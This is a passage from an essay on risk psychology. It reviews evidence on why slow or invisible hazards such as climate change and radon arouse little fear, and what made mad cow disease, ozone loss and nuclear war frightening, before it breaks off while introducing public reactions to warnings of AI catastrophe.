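Almost all the evidence on death tolls concerns sympathy for strangers, and donors are in no danger themselves. Someone reading a warning about extinction, however, could die along with her family. Her fear of dying need not weaken because billions of others would die too, just as a passenger is no calmer on a full plane than on an empty one. She might survive a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, but not one that kills everyone.

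The dread ratings tend to be higher for hazards that kill many people at once, which suggests that larger death tolls arouse more fear. But those hazards differ in other ways too, so the ratings cannot show how the number of deaths alone affects fear. To test that, researchers would have to describe the same danger to everyone, vary how many people it would kill, and ask each person how afraid they were for themselves.

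## Why slow and distant hazards arouse little worry: the case of climate change

Climate change is a useful precedent for warnings about AI because scientists were warning about it long before most people could notice any harm. Pollsters have also tracked public opinion about it for an unusually long time. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026) traces Americans' worry back to 1989.

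By 2006, warnings about global warming had frightened few people. In her paper on long-term risk, subtitled "Why Global Warming Does Not Scare Us (Yet)", Weber argues that fear and worry prompt people to protect themselves, and that global warming does not arouse these feelings.

### Why the alarm stays silent

Weber claims that worry drives protective action, that personal experience worries people more than statistics do, and that how risky a hazard feels depends on features other than its measured size.

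As evidence that worry is linked to action, she cites findings that women worry more than men about financial risks, join voluntary pension plans more often and pay more into them. She also cites survey data in which people in countries more worried about global warming were more willing to pay higher gasoline prices to protect the environment. Both findings compare groups that differ in many other ways. For example, women may save more because they expect to live longer.

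Experience can calm people as well as alarm them, because people who learn from it usually underweight rare harms, as they did in Weber's card experiment. In another of her examples, doctors who have seen thousands of uneventful vaccinations worry less than parents who have read that about one vaccinated child in 14,000 has a seizure. Weber expected experience to keep most Americans calm about global warming, because noticeable serious harm would remain rare in many regions for years. Climate scientists, however, had seen the effects in the Arctic and on Pacific islands, and their training made them more likely to act on statistics.

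The third claim draws on research on dread. People who think of climate change as a gradual shift in temperature and rainfall see it as familiar and controllable, since they could move, for example, from Miami to Vancouver. Only rapid, catastrophic change, or hardship for future generations, has the features that arouse dread. Sinaceur and Heath found that wording also affects fear, since reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used a scientific name for the same disease.

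Weber predicted that growing personal evidence of global warming would eventually be extremely effective in making people worry, though perhaps too late. If she was right, worry should have grown as damaging weather became more common, especially among people who lived through it.

### Delay and distance

Fear tends to rise as a danger approaches. Weber suggests that this is partly because people picture near events in more concrete detail than distant ones, an idea that comes from Trope and Liberman. Someone who agrees to speak at a conference in two years thinks of it in general terms, perhaps as a chance to present her work. The weekend before, she thinks about the flight, the hotel and the unfinished slides. Similarly, coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years is an abstraction, while a hurricane that will arrive tomorrow means boarding up particular windows. Concrete details arouse feelings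 that abstractions mostly do not, so the distant flood causes little worry. The cost of preventing it, however, is immediate and easy to picture, as when a driver pays more for gasoline.

Economists describe the preference for the present with a discount function, which gives the weight of a cost or benefit that is t years away. A constant interest rate produces an exponential function, but people's choices look more like a hyperbolic one:

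exponential: weight = 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t

hyperbolic: weight = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

Suppose k is 0.25. A benefit then loses 20% of its weight if it comes in one year instead of today, but only 10% if it comes in six years instead of five. After 50 years its weight is still about 0.07, whereas a benefit that lost 20% every year would have almost none. People who discount this way still give the distant future some weight, but they have difficulty acting on it because any sacrifice today counts at full weight.

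Weber regards the hyperbolic formula as mostly a restatement of the problem. She and Johnson proposed that people asked to wait for something first think of reasons to have it now, which makes it harder to then think of reasons to wait. People became much more patient when researchers had them first list the reasons for waiting. Weber left open whether changing the order in this way would also change how much at risk people feel.

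Many campaigners concluded that they should reduce the *psychological distance* of climate change, the sense that it will happen far in the future, in a remote place or to other people. Weber also thought that making the consequences seem closer in time and space was a promising way to raise concern. But van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reviewed the evidence in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023) and found little support for treating distance as a major barrier to action.

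A review of 27 opinion polls and 30 experiments found that most people do not think climate change is far away, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023). As early as 1997, 48% of Americans said that global warming had already begun, the news site Grist reports in its account of the review. Nearly half of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

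But the answers depend heavily on the question. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes one poll in which 82% of Europeans said climate change was affecting their everyday lives, and another in which only 21% of British people said it had already affected them significantly. People also still expect climate change to harm others more than themselves. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, 2026), 68% of Americans expected at least moderate harm to future generations, 58% to people in the United States and 45% to themselves.

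The experiments cast more doubt on the campaigners' advice. More than 80% found no evidence that making climate change seem closer increased support for policies, donations or greener behavior. In some surveys, support was higher among people who saw climate change as more distant. Reynolds mentions people who expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves. They strongly favored climate policies, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer.

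The polls are weaker evidence against Weber's explanation than against the advice. They asked people when and where climate change is happening, and a person can correctly answer "now" and "here" without picturing anything in particular. A thesis by Keller challenges the explanation more directly. People read a news report about a flood, either in a country they felt attached to or in one they did not. Emotional reactions differed between the two versions, but perception of the risk, support for policies and behavior did not. Still, this was one experiment, and readers may have felt sympathy for the flood's victims rather than worry about climate change.

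### Is there a limited supply of worry?

Even a campaign that raised worry about climate change might only divert it from other dangers. Weber describes a *finite pool of worry*, in which people can worry only so much, so more worry about one risk leaves less for others. She suggests, for example, that fear of terrorism after September 11, 2001 reduced Americans' concern about the environment.

Her main evidence on climate comes from Hansen, Marx and Weber's *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (2004). They asked 14 Argentine farmers to choose crops for an imaginary farm and to rate four worries from 0 to 10. The farmers then received a forecast of a very dry spring and repeated the exercise. The totals in the last row are sums of the four averages.

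| Worry about | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of seed, fertilizer and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Total | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Political worry fell as climate worry rose, although the exercise assumed the same political situation both times. Weber's 2006 paper describes these two changes but omits the largest, a 1.8-point rise in worry about input prices. Total worry rose by 2.4 points, whereas it should have stayed the same if the farmers had a fixed supply of worry. The fall in political worry was only half a point and was not significant at the 5% level. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast, but among 14 people that is not significant either.

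Although the forecast was a statistical description, it made the farmers more worried. They had all lived with the weather of the Pampas, so they could presumably picture what a dry spring would do to a field.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, since a frightening new disease should have displaced worry about the climate if people have a finite pool of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the residents' four ratings of the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19.

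After the pandemic began, people talked about climate change less than half as much, but thought it almost as serious as before. Among tweets with a UK location, the share that mentioned "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months.

Evensen and colleagues measured perceived seriousness, but a person can rate a problem as serious without worrying about it. The school strikes and other climate protests of 2019 may also have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), asked directly about worry in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They concluded that attention may be finite, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

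An early report from the same project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found in about 20,000 survey responses that people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Johnson and Tversky similarly found that sad newspaper stories raised people's estimates of unrelated risks. The survey result might only mean, however, that anxious people choose higher numbers on every scale. Either way, campaigners have little reason to fear that a warning about one danger will make people stop worrying about another, though they must compete for attention.

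### One precaution and then no more

Weber also describes a *single-action bias*, in which a worried person takes one precaution and then stops. In the early 1990s she found that Illinois farmers who were concerned about global warming tended to change how they grew crops, change how they priced them, or lobby the government. Hardly any did more than one, though a combination might have protected them better. She thinks the first step removes the feeling of danger, and with it the motive for a second. She compares the farmers to radiologists, who often stop searching an X-ray after finding one abnormality.

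The farmers may simply have chosen the measure that suited them best, or the only one they could afford. The Argentine study does little to rule this out. Hansen and colleagues found no sign of the bias in the crop-planning exercise, where farmers who expected to pay more attention to one kind of decision did not expect to pay less to others. They did find that farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate, with a correlation of −0.52, and less likely to have bought crop insurance, at −0.47. But at most 27 people answered any of the questionnaires and only 8% of the farmers irrigated, so the first correlation depends on about two farmers. The second could be explained by farmers who can store grain until prices recover having less need for insurance.

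Later researchers studied a related fear, that people who recycle or cycle to work will feel they have done enough and lose interest in politics. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) describes one of the few studies to follow the same people over several years. Omid Ghasemi and coworkers used surveys of almost 2,800 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People with greener habits were also more likely to sign petitions, attend demonstrations and support climate policies. But when someone's green habits increased in one year, they were neither more nor less likely to do these things the next year.

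Experiments give mixed results on whether messages about personal green behavior discourage collective action. In US surveys described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior?*, reminding people of their past green behavior made them feel more strongly that they had done enough, but it did not make them less willing to act with others. In research reported in Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025), however, messages that covered only personal behavior made people less willing to commit to voting or demonstrating. Those messages may have had this effect by suggesting that personal habits are what matters, rather than by relieving people's worry.

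The central step in Weber's explanation is that worry falls after people act, but none of these accounts mentions measuring whether it did. The reminder study comes closest, and in that study feeling that they had done enough did not stop people from wanting to do more. Single-action bias may well exist among farmers and radiologists, but there is little evidence that it weakens support for climate policy.

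### Does worry lead to action?

The Argentine farmers also help test Weber's claim that worry drives protective action. The dry forecast made them more worried about the climate, yet most kept to the crop rotation their farming association recommended. On one of the two imaginary pieces of land, they reduced the average number of maize plots from 1.9 to 1.5 out of six. Maize yields tend to suffer in such dry years, so a farmer acting on calculation alone would have made the same change. To separate the effects of worry and calculation, researchers would have to change one without the other.

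Bechtoldt et al. (2021), in *Addressing the climate change adaptation puzzle*, drew on earlier meta-analyses and found that one of the strongest predictors of whether people protect themselves from climate hazards is whether they believe the protection will work. A homeowner who is terrified of floods but thinks barriers are useless has no reason to buy one. This is consistent with Weber's view that worry may be necessary for action but not sufficient.

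It is hard to show that worry is even necessary for people to support public policy. Worried people may favor a carbon tax because they are worried, or because their values lead them both to worry and to favor the tax. Ghasemi and coworkers concluded that personal action, collective action and policy support all express values that people already have, and worry could easily express those values too. Kris De Meyer, a neuroscientist quoted by Grist, argues that people often adopt beliefs to justify what they already do. A correlation between worry and policy support would fit all of these explanations. Keller's experiment avoids this problem by changing the feeling directly, and it found no effect on policy support.

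### Living through extreme weather

Weber's most testable prediction was that people would come to worry about climate change once they experienced its effects. By April 2026, 46% of Americans said they had personally experienced the effects of global warming, according to the Yale and George Mason survey. This figure cannot show that experience made them worry, because people who already worry are more likely to attribute a hot summer to climate change. Peter Howe, a geographer interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*, says that studies based on measured weather rather than people's own reports give mixed results.

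In *Extreme weather events and climate change concern*, Konisky, Hughes and Kaylor matched several years of American survey answers with a government database of storms, floods, heat and droughts, rather than relying on people's own reports of the weather. They found a positive but modest relationship between extreme weather and concern. Ghasemi (2025) describes the wider research as mixed. Some studies found that extreme weather increases worry, support for climate policy and votes for Green parties, while others found no effect on beliefs, concern or behavior.

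One reason for the weak results is that people can't tell from the weather alone whether climate change caused it. A homeowner whose house floods learns that floods are dangerous, but she learns about climate change only if she thinks it caused the flood. Weber mentioned this condition in a footnote, and it has turned out to be important. A review summarized in Climate Advocacy Lab's *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs* concludes that experience may promote action only if people first attribute it to climate change, and that rare events probably have little influence unless they are recent. Even recent events may not affect people who firmly reject climate change.

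People also remember the weather poorly. Florida farmers interviewed by Hansen and colleagues recalled more extreme years since 1970 than local measurements showed, and some remembered every year since 1992 as extreme. In Argentina, farmers who wanted more rain in December remembered wetter Decembers than farmers who wanted less. If people whose income depends on the weather misremember it, office workers are unlikely to notice a slow trend.

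A national disaster may have a larger effect. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022, and the psychologist Ben Newell, writing for UNSW, thinks this was almost certainly linked to the Black Summer bushfires of 2019–20. The timing fits, but a national figure cannot show whether people near the fires changed their views more than people who watched them on television. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found that people who had heard about the Australian fires were no more likely than others to change their view of how serious climate change is.

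### Experience, media or politics?

In 2011, more than two decades after Gallup began asking, only 25% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming. That share had risen to 45% by 2017 and has stayed roughly level since, at 46% in 2020 and 44% in March 2026, while the planet has continued to warm.

Gallup's data offer some support for the idea that personal experience increases worry. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, large majorities of Americans said that the winter had been unusually warm, and each time worry was at least five points higher than the year before. But Donald Trump also took office in early 2017, so the rise that year has at least two possible causes. In 2026, people were more likely to call the winter unusually cold than unusually warm, but worry was still close to its record high.

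The division between the parties is much harder to explain by experience:

| Worry "a great deal" about global warming | Average, 2009–2016 | Average since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 49% | 69% |
| Independents | 29% | 45% |
| Republicans | 15% | 11% |

In 2026 the Republican figure was 6%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Democrats and Republicans tend to live in different places, but their weather doesn't differ enough to have alarmed one party and reassured the other. Politics could also determine what people conclude from the same weather, since 82% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans think the effects of global warming have begun.

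These averages do not show how politics affects worry. Voters may follow their party's leaders or react against a president they dislike. Gallup suggests that the Trump administration's reversal of climate policies may explain why concern remained high in 2026. Some of the widening gap may also come from people changing parties. Gallup interviews a new sample each year, so a worried Republican who becomes an independent lowers the Republican average.

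The media must have played some part, because nobody can feel the planet's average temperature and people had to hear about global warming from someone. But worry does not closely follow the amount of coverage. In the Yale and George Mason surveys, the share of people who came across the subject in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021–22 to 39% in 2026. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes climate change as a background issue in that election year, behind prices, war and AI. The share who were "very worried" in the Yale and George Mason surveys also fell, but less steeply, from 35%, which Zhang reported as a record, to 29%. Apparently, people who have decided that a problem is serious can stay worried without constant reminders.

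Politics therefore explains who became worried better than either experience or the volume of news does. Weber was right that decades of scientific warnings can leave most people without strong worry, and that bad weather can raise it somewhat. But experience has had only a weak effect, and description has had a larger one than she expected. In April 2026, 66% of Americans said they were at least somewhat worried about global warming, while 46% said they had experienced its effects, so at least 20% were worried without having experienced them. People can also worry about new hazards they haven't experienced. UPI (2026) reports that 46% of Americans in the Gallup poll worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, although few of them are likely to live near one.

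This worry may not be the alarm Weber had in mind. The same spring, 44% of Americans told Gallup they worried "a great deal" and 29% told Yale and George Mason they were "very worried", so the measured level of worry depends partly on the question's wording. Although two-thirds of Americans reported at least some worry, 69% said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends.

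## What has made invisible hazards frightening

Many people worry about climate change without having felt its effects, so their worry must come from something other than experience. Names, metaphors, films and the sight of other frightened people may all have helped make earlier hazards frightening, though the evidence is much better for some of these than for others. Radon is a useful example of failure, because officials and psychologists spent years trying to get householders to act on it and measured how little they achieved.

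### A name people can picture

In 1996 scientists concluded that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, might infect people. The human disease takes years to develop, so diners could not detect the danger in a steak, just as householders cannot smell radon. Yet *Risk Perception of the "Mad Cow Disease" in France* (Setbon, Raude and colleagues, 2005) describes a long period of fear and an unprecedented collapse in the beef market. In November 2000 a junior health minister warned that France would very probably see several dozen human cases. According to Just Food, panic spread immediately, and education boards throughout the country stopped serving beef at school.

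Sinaceur, Heath and Cole (2005), in *Emotional and Deliberative Reactions to a Public Crisis*, studied whether the name "mad cow" contributed to fear of the disease. French people ate less beef in the months after newspapers ran many articles using that name, but not after articles that used scientific names. The government agency they studied responded to the scientific names instead. Newspapers may have saved "mad cow" for their most alarming stories, so these data cannot show that the name itself put people off beef. In a laboratory study where the researchers varied the name, people who read "mad cow" based their choices on their emotional reactions alone, while those who read a scientific name also considered how likely they thought the harm was.

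The fear of mad cow disease evidently lasted, on and off, for at least four years. People acted on it, but they could do so by buying chicken instead of beef. They also had more than the disease's name to frighten them, because people in Britain had already died of the human form and television had shown sick cows staggering.

### A hole in the sky

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. CFCs and the ozone layer are both invisible, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

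Ungar (2000), in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, examines why the ozone hole engaged the public when climate change did not. He attributes this partly to "bridging metaphors", familiar images from popular culture that make unfamiliar science easy to grasp. People could picture dangerous rays coming through a hole in the Earth's protective shield, as in a science-fiction film. Ozone loss also caused a "hot crisis", meaning that the risk seemed immediate, concrete and relevant to daily life. Anyone who had been sunburned could imagine what stronger sunlight would do. Climate change did not seem as immediate, and its "greenhouse effect" metaphor was less alarming because a greenhouse is a pleasant place.

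The order of events makes it hard to give the metaphor most of the credit. Americans began to give up CFC sprays in the 1970s, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, years before anybody talked of a hole. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs, in 1987. The image may well have helped to win support for the treaty. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the impact of both the 1974 warning, which came with a call for a boycott, and the treaty.

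Falling aerosol sales and a treaty on CFCs show that people acted, but not how afraid they were or for how long. Acting was also easy. A shopper could switch to a roll-on deodorant, and manufacturers could replace CFCs far more easily than a country can replace fossil fuels.

### Catastrophe on film

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and survivors sicken from radiation. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the films that raised the importance of an issue and mobilized the public.

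The evidence for that is weaker than the film's reputation suggests. The film clearly upset many viewers, but polls taken around the broadcast found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy. It also did not create the movement against nuclear weapons, since up to a million people had already marched in New York in June 1982. It is hard to tell how long the film kept viewers afraid, because tension between the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear war in the news.

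Researchers have better data on *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which global warming disrupts ocean currents and New York freezes within days. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans before and after its release. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who had not, and said they were more willing to do something about it. Some of that difference may have existed before they saw the film, and people who say they are willing to act may not do so. Only about one adult in ten saw the film in a theater, and national opinion barely changed.

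A film can give people a detailed picture of a disaster, but it can also make the disaster look like fiction. A viewer who knows that New York cannot freeze in a few days may come away with a vivid image but no fear.

### Learning fear from others

Monkeys can learn to fear something by watching another monkey's reaction to it. Susan Mineka and her coworkers studied rhesus monkeys that had grown up in cages and did not fear snakes. Loewenstein and colleagues report that these monkeys became afraid almost instantly after they saw a monkey from the wild react to a snake with fear. The new fear was strong and persistent, although the snake had not hurt either animal.

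The monkeys did not learn to fear flowers in the same way, so seeing another's fear may teach fear of only some dangers. They could also see the snake, whereas someone watching a worried scientist on television can't see the hazard. People can presumably learn calm from each other too, and few householders have seen a neighbor look frightened of a basement.

The psychiatrist Simon Wessely found a similar process in his case studies of mass panics. Typically, somebody sees something frightening or hears a vivid rumor, becomes anxious, and hyperventilates or collapses. Others see this and become anxious, and soon most of the room has the same symptoms. A rumor alone can start this process, so people can panic without having seen any harm, or even any hazard.

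### How fear builds and collapses

Loewenstein and colleagues think something similar can happen to a whole society. A vivid case, or a cluster of them, gets heavy media coverage and frightens people. Fear makes the danger seem more likely, which makes people more afraid. Frightened people presumably also follow the story more closely, which gives editors a reason to run more of it. The result is a *public panic*, a surge of concern that is usually unrelated to any sudden change in the risk and collapses as suddenly as it began. Their American examples include the alarms over herpes and missing children.

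A simple sum shows how such a loop can magnify a small scare. Suppose that one news story raises public fear by 1 unit, and that each unit of fear leads to enough new coverage and higher estimates of the risk to add another g units. The total is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.5, fear reaches 2 units. If g is 0.9, it reaches 10, and if g is 1 or more, it keeps growing until something else stops it. So two equally dangerous hazards could arouse very different amounts of fear because one is easier for journalists to write about. The loop can also end a panic. If reporters run out of new cases and g falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the fear coverage can sustain drops from 10 units to 2. These values are invented. Loewenstein's group explains the rise of panics in much more detail than their collapse.

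Panics can lead to action while they last. Loewenstein and colleagues write that public alarm over Alar, a chemical used on apples, and over cyanide in Chilean grapes forced reluctant officials to respond to risks that experts considered inconsequential. But a government can take fruit off the shelves in a day, whereas this kind of fear would fade before officials could deal with a hazard that requires years of work.

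Worry about climate change has not collapsed in this way, even though people now see less about it in the media. A concern that has become part of people's politics may last longer than one that depends on a run of shocking stories.

### Radon, the failure

Apathy was the most common response to radon in New Jersey in the mid-1980s, according to *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987). Officials had thought radon might cause a panic because it involved radiation, cancer and a high risk, and was hard to remove. They therefore set up a telephone hotline for people with questions and did not try to send information directly to residents of the worst areas.

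Even people who had found radon at home were not very frightened. Weinstein, Sandman and Klotz (1989), in *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon*, surveyed 141 New Jersey residents whose first test had shown more radon than the EPA's action level of 4 picocuries per liter. On scales from 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.6 for concern, 2.7 for worry and only 2.2 for fright. Ratings of the problem's seriousness rose modestly with the amount of radon in the basement (correlation 0.33). A combined distress score, which included fear, worry and anger, had no statistically significant correlation with the radon level (0.10).

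This is some of the best evidence that people's judgments about radon respond to the danger while their feelings do not, as the risk-as-feelings hypothesis predicts. But fewer than half of the people invited agreed to take part, and those who thought their problem was more serious tended to be more distressed.

Weinstein and Sandman, with Roberts, then tried to make the danger more personal. In *Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior*, a 1991 experiment with 647 people, some householders were told by phone and letter that they lived in a high-risk area. They became more willing to admit that their own homes might have high radon levels, but they ordered no more tests than the others.

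A larger experiment showed what was missing. In *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change*, Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues (1998) sent a basic video about radon to homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, where most homes had high levels. They then selected 1,897 people who were undecided about testing, or had decided to test but not yet done so, and divided them into four groups. One group got no second video. Another got a video about the risk in Columbus, with pictures of affected local homes. A third got a video on how to test and a form to order a kit for as little as $7, and the last group got both. The table shows how many people in each group ordered a test in the next nine or ten weeks.

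| Second video | Undecided people who ordered a test | People planning to test who ordered one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Local risk | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| How to test, with order form | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 18.7% | 35.8% |

The risk video raised perceived risk from about 2.3 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Of the undecided people who saw it without the instructions and form, 42% moved at least as far as deciding to test, compared with 19% of those who saw no second video. But the risk video by itself did not increase test orders. Instructions and a form quadrupled orders among people who already planned to test, and adding the risk video made almost no difference for them. It did increase orders among undecided people who also had the form.

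Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues measured perceived risk, not fear, so the risk video may have convinced people without frightening them. A frightening video might have done better. Even so, the how-to video worked without covering how common or serious high radon levels were. It probably worked more by saving people effort than by building their confidence, since most had already thought testing was fairly easy.

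In the winter of 1988, a mass-media campaign in the Washington, D.C. area sold more than 100,000 radon test kits, but testing alone does not remove radon. *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation* (Doyle, McClelland and colleagues, 1990) estimated that about 33,000 homes in the area had at least five times the EPA's action level. Only 1.2% of those households, about 400, had taken convincing steps to fix the problem as a result of the campaign.

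Doyle and colleagues found that people did much more about radon in Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive campaign. More than 40% of the 303 recent home buyers they interviewed had bought a house that was tested for radon at the time of sale. Of the houses that tested above the action level, 54% were repaired. Somewhat more than a fifth of all houses with high levels were therefore repaired, assuming they were as likely to be tested as others. A buyer who finds radon before signing can ask the seller to deal with it, so both have a financial reason to act even if neither is afraid.

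More recent results from Ireland are similar. For *Behaviourally-informed household communications increase uptake of radon tests*, Timmons and Lunn (2023) sent letters offering a free radon test to 3,500 homes in high-risk areas. Of the households that received the government's usual letter, 22% ordered a test. This rose to 33% with a shorter letter, which said that a test had been "reserved" for them, gave a deadline and stated that one in five homes had high levels. Because these changes were tested together, the results don't show which one mattered.

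Other households got the improved letter in a redesigned envelope, with or without a map of radon risk in their county. *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2022) had reported an earlier experiment with 1,700 people, in which interactive maps raised worry and stated willingness to test. In the mailing, 26% of the households that got a map ordered a test, compared with 30% of those that got the same letter and envelope without one. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the map helped.

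Some people act on radon because they are worried. In interviews reported in *Residents' perceptions of radon health risks*, most of those who had tested or made repairs both understood the risk and worried about their families, especially their children. One had a daughter who had slept in the basement for 13 years. That parent could picture a particular person, not just a figure for the county. But people explaining a past decision may give the reasons that sound best, so the interviews cannot show that worry came before the decision.

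### What frightening messages do

Radon may be an unusually hard case. Psychologists have tested *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation, on subjects from smoking to cancer screening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. Fear appeals had a real but modest effect, shifting attitudes, intentions and behavior in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

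The average covers attitudes and intentions as well as behavior, and the radon results show how much these can differ. Among the undecided homeowners in Columbus, the risk video succeeded if measured by intentions but failed if measured by orders. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

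It is also unclear whether fear produces the effect. Only 71 of the 248 studies analyzed by Tannenbaum and colleagues measured fear, usually just to check that the message was frightening. A message that describes a danger also gives people reasons to avoid it, so they might follow its advice without feeling afraid. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* describes a theory from Baumeister and coworkers that emotion mostly helps people learn from what they have done. For example, a driver who is terrified after overtaking on a bend learns not to do it again. If fear usually works this way, it should have much less influence when people have never experienced the danger.

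Psychologists have long argued that a frightening message needs to tell people what they can do. Such advice can reassure people that the recommended action works, that they can carry it out, or both. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals with at least one of these reassurances were more effective, but that those with neither did not backfire. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined the two separately across 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Messages had more influence on intentions and behavior when they said that the action works, but telling people they could carry it out made no difference.

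This is consistent with the radon results, because the order form in Columbus made testing easier, whereas most of these messages could only describe an action as easy. But it suggests a problem for warnings about dangers that no individual can prevent, because people can be assured that a tetanus vaccine works but not that signing a petition will avert a global danger.

### Do people shut out messages that are too frightening?

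An older worry is that strong fear makes people stop listening. In a 1953 experiment on dental hygiene, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found that the most frightening lecture changed students' habits the least. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, the defensive reactions they identified were not paying attention, turning against the speaker, and *defensive avoidance*, which includes forgetting the message, losing interest, and denying or playing down the threat. Hevey (2017), in *Radon Risk and Remediation*, counts defensive reactions among the reasons that radon warnings fail. In Columbus, people who had just heard that 73% of local homes had high radon levels put the chance that their own home did at 54%.

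Tannenbaum and colleagues examined studies that compared at least three levels of fear and found no evidence that very frightening messages work worse than moderately frightening ones, as they would if defensive avoidance were the rule. They also tested three predictions from *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. None of the three held, including the prediction that messages mentioning death work worse when they ask people to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on this theory when they argue that most people will dismiss warnings of human extinction, so that part of their argument is weak.

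However, these experiments could easily miss people who avoid the message altogether. A participant who has agreed to watch a film about lung cancer will usually watch it, while the same person at home can change the channel. Fear appeals can also backfire in particular cases, even if they rarely do so on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports that when Nyhan and coworkers showed people images of sick children to promote vaccination, belief in the false link between vaccines and autism increased.

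Researchers still disagree about how to read this evidence. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and coworkers reopened the argument in 2018 by concluding that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and several other groups replied. The average in the large analysis supports the more favorable view for attitudes and intentions, but the pessimists have a better case on behavior.

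### Harm that people can remember

Trippenbach and colleagues add that *The Day After* had an advantage that a film about an unprecedented disaster would lack. Nobody had lived through a full nuclear war, but everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people in 1983 still remembered the burned cities of the Second World War. The film could draw on those memories, so it only had to make people imagine the same destruction on a larger scale.

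The other hazards that alarmed the public also resembled some harm that people already knew. Mad cow disease had killed people in Britain by the time the French stopped buying beef. The ozone warning of 1974 is the closest example of a hazard that had not yet done harm, since it rested entirely on chemistry. But it predicted skin cancer, which doctors already saw every day, so people only had to imagine more cases.

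To fear an invisible hazard, people seem to need a harm they can picture and a visible connection between that harm and the hazard. Radon frightens few people even though everybody knows what lung cancer is, and nothing about a case of lung cancer shows that gas in the basement caused it. People who saw photographs of Hiroshima already knew what had destroyed it. A few famous cases cannot prove this explanation, especially since people easily forget hazards that never frightened anyone.

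By this standard, AI catastrophe is harder to warn about than nuclear war was. People have seen machines turn on humanity only in fiction. The harms AI has already done, such as helping someone commit fraud, have a clear cause but look nothing like human extinction.

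## What warnings of AI catastrophe have done to public feeling

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many similar warnings have followed, and researchers have begun to test how people respond to them.

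Research on other hazards gives reasons to expect both weak and strong fear of an AI catastrophe. Fear should be weaker because there have been no victims, the risk is expressed in experts' percentages, and people use helpful AI products every day. It should be stronger because the outcome would be dreadful and films have depicted hostile machines, and perhaps also because the technology is new.

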